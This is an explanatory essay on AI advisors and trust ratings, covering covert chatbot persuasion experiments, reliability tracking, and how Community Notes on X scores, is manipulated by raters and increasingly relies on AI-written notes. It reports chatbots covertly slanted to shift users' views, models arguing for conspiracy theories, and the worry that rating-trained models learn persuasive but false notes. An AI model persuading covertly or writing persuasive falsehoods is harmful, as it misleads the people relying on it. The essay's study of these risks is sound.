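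### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A large experiment suggests that a biased chatbot does little to change its users' political views over time, even if people readily follow AI advisors. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

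After eight weeks, the covert slant had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the political danger, since a chatbot can't force users to have them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the large effects in studies have not shown up in the real world.

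This is good evidence that ordinary use of a slanted chatbot does not steadily change people's political views. It is weaker evidence about trust judgments, because the chatbot's covert slant could appear only when its subject came up. Someone who asks whether a shop is safe has already raised the subject and requested a verdict. In the lie-detection experiment, people who requested a verdict were far more likely to act on it.

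The user also has less information to weigh against the advice than someone asking about politics. Most adults have heard about taxes or trade from friends, newspapers and politicians for years, and will hear more before they next vote. A shopper may know nothing about a small shop except what the assistant reports, and she may act within minutes, before she hears an opposing view. A fraudster can profit from a single payment without changing her outlook.

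Advice can change what people do without much changing what they think. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them a short conversation about inflation and their finances with an AI assistant, which generally recommended spending less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of inflation largely unchanged. An experiment that measures only opinions could miss this effect.

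Neither version of the persuasion experiment matches a compromised AI advisor, whose user asks for a verdict without knowing about the slant. The covert chatbot had a hidden slant, but users didn't ask it for a verdict. The open conversation addressed the question directly, but its persuasive purpose was not hidden. The effect on a choice of shop could be much larger than 1 point, but the experiment gives no way to calculate it.

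### How dependence could grow

None of these studies followed people who relied on an AI advisor for trust judgments over months or years, but they do measure some of the conditions that could lead people to grow dependent. People trusted an AI advisor from the first conversation, and feedback on its errors reduced that trust. Without feedback, students followed a bad advisor as often as a good one.

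Trust judgments usually resemble the version without feedback, although this is an inference. The students who learned to distrust a bad advisor were told the correct answer immediately after every conversation, by a source they had no reason to doubt. A shopper whose parcel never arrives gets similar feedback weeks later, but someone who receives a verdict on a news source or a friend often gets no feedback.

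Feedback is even less informative if the advisor is usually right. Suppose it is wrong at a rate *e*, independently each time, and the user learns the outcome of *k* verdicts. The chance that the user sees no mistake is

(1 − e)ᵏ

If an advisor is wrong 5% of the time, a user who learns ten outcomes has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors. If manipulation tripled the error rate to 15%, about one user in five would still see none. The students needed far fewer outcomes to spot the worst advisor, which was wrong every time.

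General warnings are a poor substitute. The students had read that the advisor might be wrong, but this did not help them tell good advisors from bad ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which made it 28% less persuasive. ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions, so the warning made people less willing to accept accurate information.

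Specific corrections work better, if people receive them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Participants who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than those who heard arguments against one, so their trust was not a sign that they had been well advised. Later corrections reversed the effect on their beliefs.

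A user's own checks are one of the few sources of such corrections. Someone who independently looks up every fifth shop will sometimes catch an error by the advisor. If months of apparently good advice lead her to stop, she loses that feedback and has even less reason to lower her trust. Her dependence could then grow without the advisor getting any better. This follows from the role of feedback in the experiments, which did not test whether people stop checking.

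Users might also lose the skill of checking an advisor through lack of practice. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill is not always a loss of control, since a driver with GPS can do without navigating by the stars. They would count it as a loss of control if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately. The ability to check an advisor is such a skill, because a user needs it most when the advisor is wrong. Sharma and colleagues did not measure whether users lost any skills.

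People may lose less by relying on an advisor than this suggests. Those who judged weekend plans without help did no better than chance, and when Loru and colleagues asked people in Rome to rate news outlets, the ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. People lose little by giving up such guesses. Skills that bring in new evidence, such as finding out who owns a website, are more valuable. An advisor that shows how it made such checks might even teach them to people who never learned how.

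An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving a random half of its participants an AI advisor for several months and then asking everyone to judge unfamiliar shops without it. If the advisor's users did worse, a reminder to check might be enough for those who had only stopped bothering, but those who had forgotten how would need practice.

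## Proposals for trust ratings that are harder to capture

Filters for AI search and limits on agents' payments can reduce the damage from a false rating, but people also need ratings they can trust. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes five tools that near-term AI could support, including context notes on misleading content across the web and a way to trace any claim to its original evidence. The tool closest to a trust rating is "reliability tracking", which would show how often a public figure's past statements turned out to be right.

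### How a reliability tracker would work

Suppose someone reads an economist's forecast that house prices will fall. A browser widget would show the economist's record next to it. To produce that record, software would gather her public statements, take a sample and note the date of each. A language model would sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what she did and when.

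The reader would see a score for each type of claim and could open the individual evaluations. The tracker could also look for patterns by topic, and might show that she is reliable on interest rates but usually wrong about house prices.

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, but few novices have time to compile one. Forethought estimates that having a model assess one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how many statements the model checks and how thoroughly. That can be too much for one reader with a passing question. Sharing the result among thousands of readers makes it cheap for each of them, but also exposes them all to any mistakes in it.

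### Why easy checking might make honesty pay

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing what public figures say, not from warning readers. It argues that a society can settle into one of two stable states. Lying is risky when lies are rare, because people find them shocking and investigate them, but it is worthwhile when lies are common and nobody bothers to investigate.

A small example shows how a tracker could move a society from one state to the other. Suppose a lie gains the speaker 1 point, and listeners catch it with probability *p*. A speaker who is caught loses 10 × *h* points, where *h* is the share of speakers who are honest, because a lie stands out more among honest people. Honesty then pays if

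10 × p × h > 1

If listeners catch 20% of lies, honesty is the better strategy only when more than half of speakers are already honest. If a tracker raises that share to 50%, honesty is the better strategy once more than a fifth of speakers are honest. A society in which 30% of speakers are honest would therefore drift toward lying without the tracker and toward honesty with it.

The example uses a fixed gain from lying, but a liar who escapes detection may gain more when people are used to honesty, because they believe what they hear more readily. The penalty also depends on whether the audience cares. A politician whose supporters enjoy an accusation may lose nothing when a widget marks it false.

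Forethought lists getting people to care as one of the main difficulties. It suggests building the tracker into platforms people already use, or starting with professional users such as investors who trade on companies' statements. Early prototypes exist, but no one seems to have tested whether a tracker makes anyone more honest. Sellers on eBay had a reason to protect their records because buyers paid more to sellers with good ones, but a pundit's audience may not reward a good record in the same way.

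### How people would game a track record

A pundit can improve a simple accuracy score by predicting near-certain events. Suppose one pundit makes 100 predictions that everyone already considers 95% likely, and 95 come true. Another makes 100 predictions that others consider 30% likely, and 50 come true. The first has the better score but has told listeners nothing new. Comparing each pundit with the prior consensus would fix this, but most claims have no measured consensus. Forethought proposes also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones that have aged badly.

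Vague claims are harder to score. Forethought would average the score over the plausible interpretations. Suppose a politician says the economy "will struggle", and the model assigns a weight of 25% to the interpretation that there will be a recession, 50% to slower growth and 25% to higher unemployment. If growth slows and unemployment rises without a recession, the politician scores 75%. A vague claim will seldom score zero, and its score depends on weights the model chose.

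Someone also has to settle disputed outcomes. Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or marking the subject as controversial. Letting users choose prevents one company from deciding every dispute, but it weakens the incentive to be honest, because a liar who cares only about his followers' opinion keeps a good score with them if they choose sources friendly to him. Marking a subject as controversial lets a speaker escape a bad score by starting an argument about the subject.

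Whoever runs the tracker could capture it without falsifying any evaluations. If the tracker samples 200 of a senator's 10,000 statements, a different 200 could make her look much better or worse. The operator also picks the model and the default sources, which most users would probably never change. Rival trackers might not correct a slant, since the models Yang and Menczer tested mostly leaned the same way.

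Forethought expects people with bad scores to attack the tracker's credibility, set up rival trackers or sue. Its main proposed defense is to publish the method, and perhaps the individual evaluations, so that others can audit them. It also proposes "flip tests" for AI systems, which change the company or ideology in a question and nothing else. If Grok judged a false claim more leniently when Musk made it than when another executive did, a flip test could reveal the bias even to people who can't see Grok's instructions.

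### How Community Notes scores agreement

Community Notes, which began as a pilot in 2021, has volunteers on X rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so no one has to decide what is true.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the core of the scoring model. It predicts each rating as

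rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's slant. The model estimates all these values from past ratings. Raters aren't asked about their politics, but the viewpoints the model finds usually match left and right. The last term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness after the other terms are accounted for, and it typically has to exceed 0.40.

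Suppose raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.2. Ninety raters on the left rate note A helpful, and ten on the right rate it unhelpful. Fifty raters from each side rate note B, and 80% of each group find it helpful.

| | Helpful ratings | Average on the left | Average on the right | Midpoint | Score (midpoint − 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
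| Note A | 90% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Note A is more popular, but the model attributes that support to the note's slant, so X would display only Note B. The actual model also pulls scores toward zero, which keeps notes with few ratings from scoring high, and X applies further checks.

Adding a thousand supporters from the left would barely help note A, so this system is harder to manipulate with fake votes than an average of star ratings. But the score measures agreement, and opponents can agree on something false. The evidence on accuracy is encouraging. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the program at X, cites outside research that found 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. It also cites a study in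 which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

### Slow notes and missing notes

Most Community Notes on X never appear, and those that do are often late. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) reports that the notes X displayed up to January 2025 took an average of 26 hours to appear. By then, most people who will ever see a post have seen it.

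The rule also gives each side something close to a veto. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral election included none for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that one such post got 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none of the notes reached consensus.

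Other studies have found similar problems. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analyzed 1.9 million notes and reached the conclusion in their title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. In October 2026, a NewsGuard study found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it examined about the US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard sells a competing kind of rating, but its result is consistent with the earlier findings.

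### Attempts to manipulate the ratings

Because notes need support from both sides, hiding a true note should be easier than displaying a false one. Most known attempts have been to hide notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which asked its Telegram subscribers, who numbered more than 160,000, to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note had appeared about three hours after it was proposed and disappeared about a day later. CJR found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. It did not show that the subscribers' votes removed the note, since a displayed note also attracts new ratings from other users.

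Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* links a coordinated effort to an unusually large loss of visible notes on 84 tweets from Conservative accounts, including that of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Nobody has established who organized the effort.

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings to see how many hostile raters it could withstand. They found that 5% to 20% of raters, working together against notes with a particular slant, could keep helpful ones from appearing. The system broke down when about 12% of raters voted down every note they found helpful, because their votes shifted the consensus that X's filter uses to identify bad raters. Even with only honest raters, the code typically failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes. These figures depend on assumptions about how people rate, so they show a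 weakness but not how often anyone exploits it. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of users supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings, so a small group might still have a large effect in practice.

Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, studied the opposite attack, in which a coordinated group poses as people with opposing views to get a poor note displayed. In simulations on real data, fewer than ten added ratings could move as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for display. The simulations covered only the core model, without X's other safeguards.

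X has since added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings the system requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. Attackers can choose which notes they rate but not which ones they are asked to rate, so the check makes it harder to get a false note displayed. It does not restore a true note that hostile raters have voted down.

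### Letting AI write the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. Models could cover far more posts, and developers could use the ratings to train them to write notes that both sides accept. The researchers, some of whom worked at X, warned that models trained this way might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, and that AI might discourage human writers and overwhelm the raters.

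X soon adopted the idea. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker had a model write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes).

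Individual raters preferred the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* looked at all 24 active AI writers over seven months and found a much larger advantage, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Much of this gap may come from the choice of posts. In Li and Bakker's trial, where humans and the AI wrote about the same posts, the human rate was also 18%. When raters rejected an AI note, their most common reason was that the post didn't need one, for example because it was a joke.

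AI did little to shorten the wait for ratings. R Street found a median wait of about six hours for notes that reached a verdict, whether AI or people wrote them. None of these comparisons included an independent check of the notes' accuracy, so the danger of persuasive but false notes remains untested.

Good evidence can also be hard for an AI writer to reach. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her bot has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere.

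### X becomes the main writer

X now runs the largest AI writer itself. The software picks posts that are likely to earn a displayed note, drafts notes with two versions of Grok, and deletes notes that start to attract bad ratings. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 this writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using only 22% of raters' effort. By September, X was displaying 86% more notes per day than before AI writers were introduced, which is a gain for a system whose main failure is missing notes.

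It also concentrates the writing in one company. In September 2026, six accounts run by X wrote 55% of all displayed notes, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*. Miller and colleagues say these accounts follow the same rules as other AI writers. But X can use Grok and search its own network for free, while outsiders must pay. In June, X's software drafted about 240,000 notes to get roughly 3,600 displayed.

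People still decide which notes appear, so X cannot simply publish a false one. But if a change to Grok made it overlook certain sources or people, X's writer might stop proposing notes about them, and raters would have no notes to judge. Human volunteers could fill the gap if enough of them keep writing. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI.

### Inspection, appeal, choice and control

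Four properties affect how easily someone could capture a rating system and how hard it would be to undo the damage.

| Property | Reliability tracking | Community Notes on X |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders inspect the evidence? | Planned | Yes, after about two days |
| Can someone appeal a rating? | The design has no appeal procedure | Further ratings can reverse a decision |
| Can users change raters? | Planned, by choosing sources and adjusting the method | No, X's scoring decides for everyone |
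| Can one party alter the result? | Yes, through the choice of statements, model and default sources | No single rater can, but X sets the rules and writes most displayed notes |

The middle column contains only arguments about a tool that has not been publicly tested at scale. Community Notes has been running for years, and its openness to inspection is the feature outsiders have tested most thoroughly. X publishes the code and ratings so that anyone can audit them, and both simulation studies relied on this access.

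Publication has limits, however. In May 2026, Indicator analyzed the public data and described the people behind the leading AI accounts as hobbyists and researchers. X's role became clear only months later, when its own engineers described it. Inspection also depends on the operator's consent. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) says the company first built its version on X's open algorithm, but Truong and colleagues could not study Meta's version because the company doesn't give researchers access to its data or algorithm.

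The closest thing to an appeal on Community Notes is waiting for more ratings, and X locks a note's status after two weeks. This has had mixed results in practice. More ratings can remove a bad note, but Shadow of Ezra also asked its subscribers to use this route. An appeal to a person who reviews new evidence would be harder to flood with votes, but it would give that person some of the power that Community Notes tries to spread out.

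Neither design has been tested to see whether users benefit from changing raters. The agent registry ERC-8004 allows it, but a choice of scoring services helps little when most of the ratings they use are doubtful.

To partly check whether X has altered a result, outsiders can run the published code on the published ratings and compare the outcome with the notes X displayed. This could expose a secretly changed score within days, but it could not expose a change in which posts X's own writer chooses to cover.
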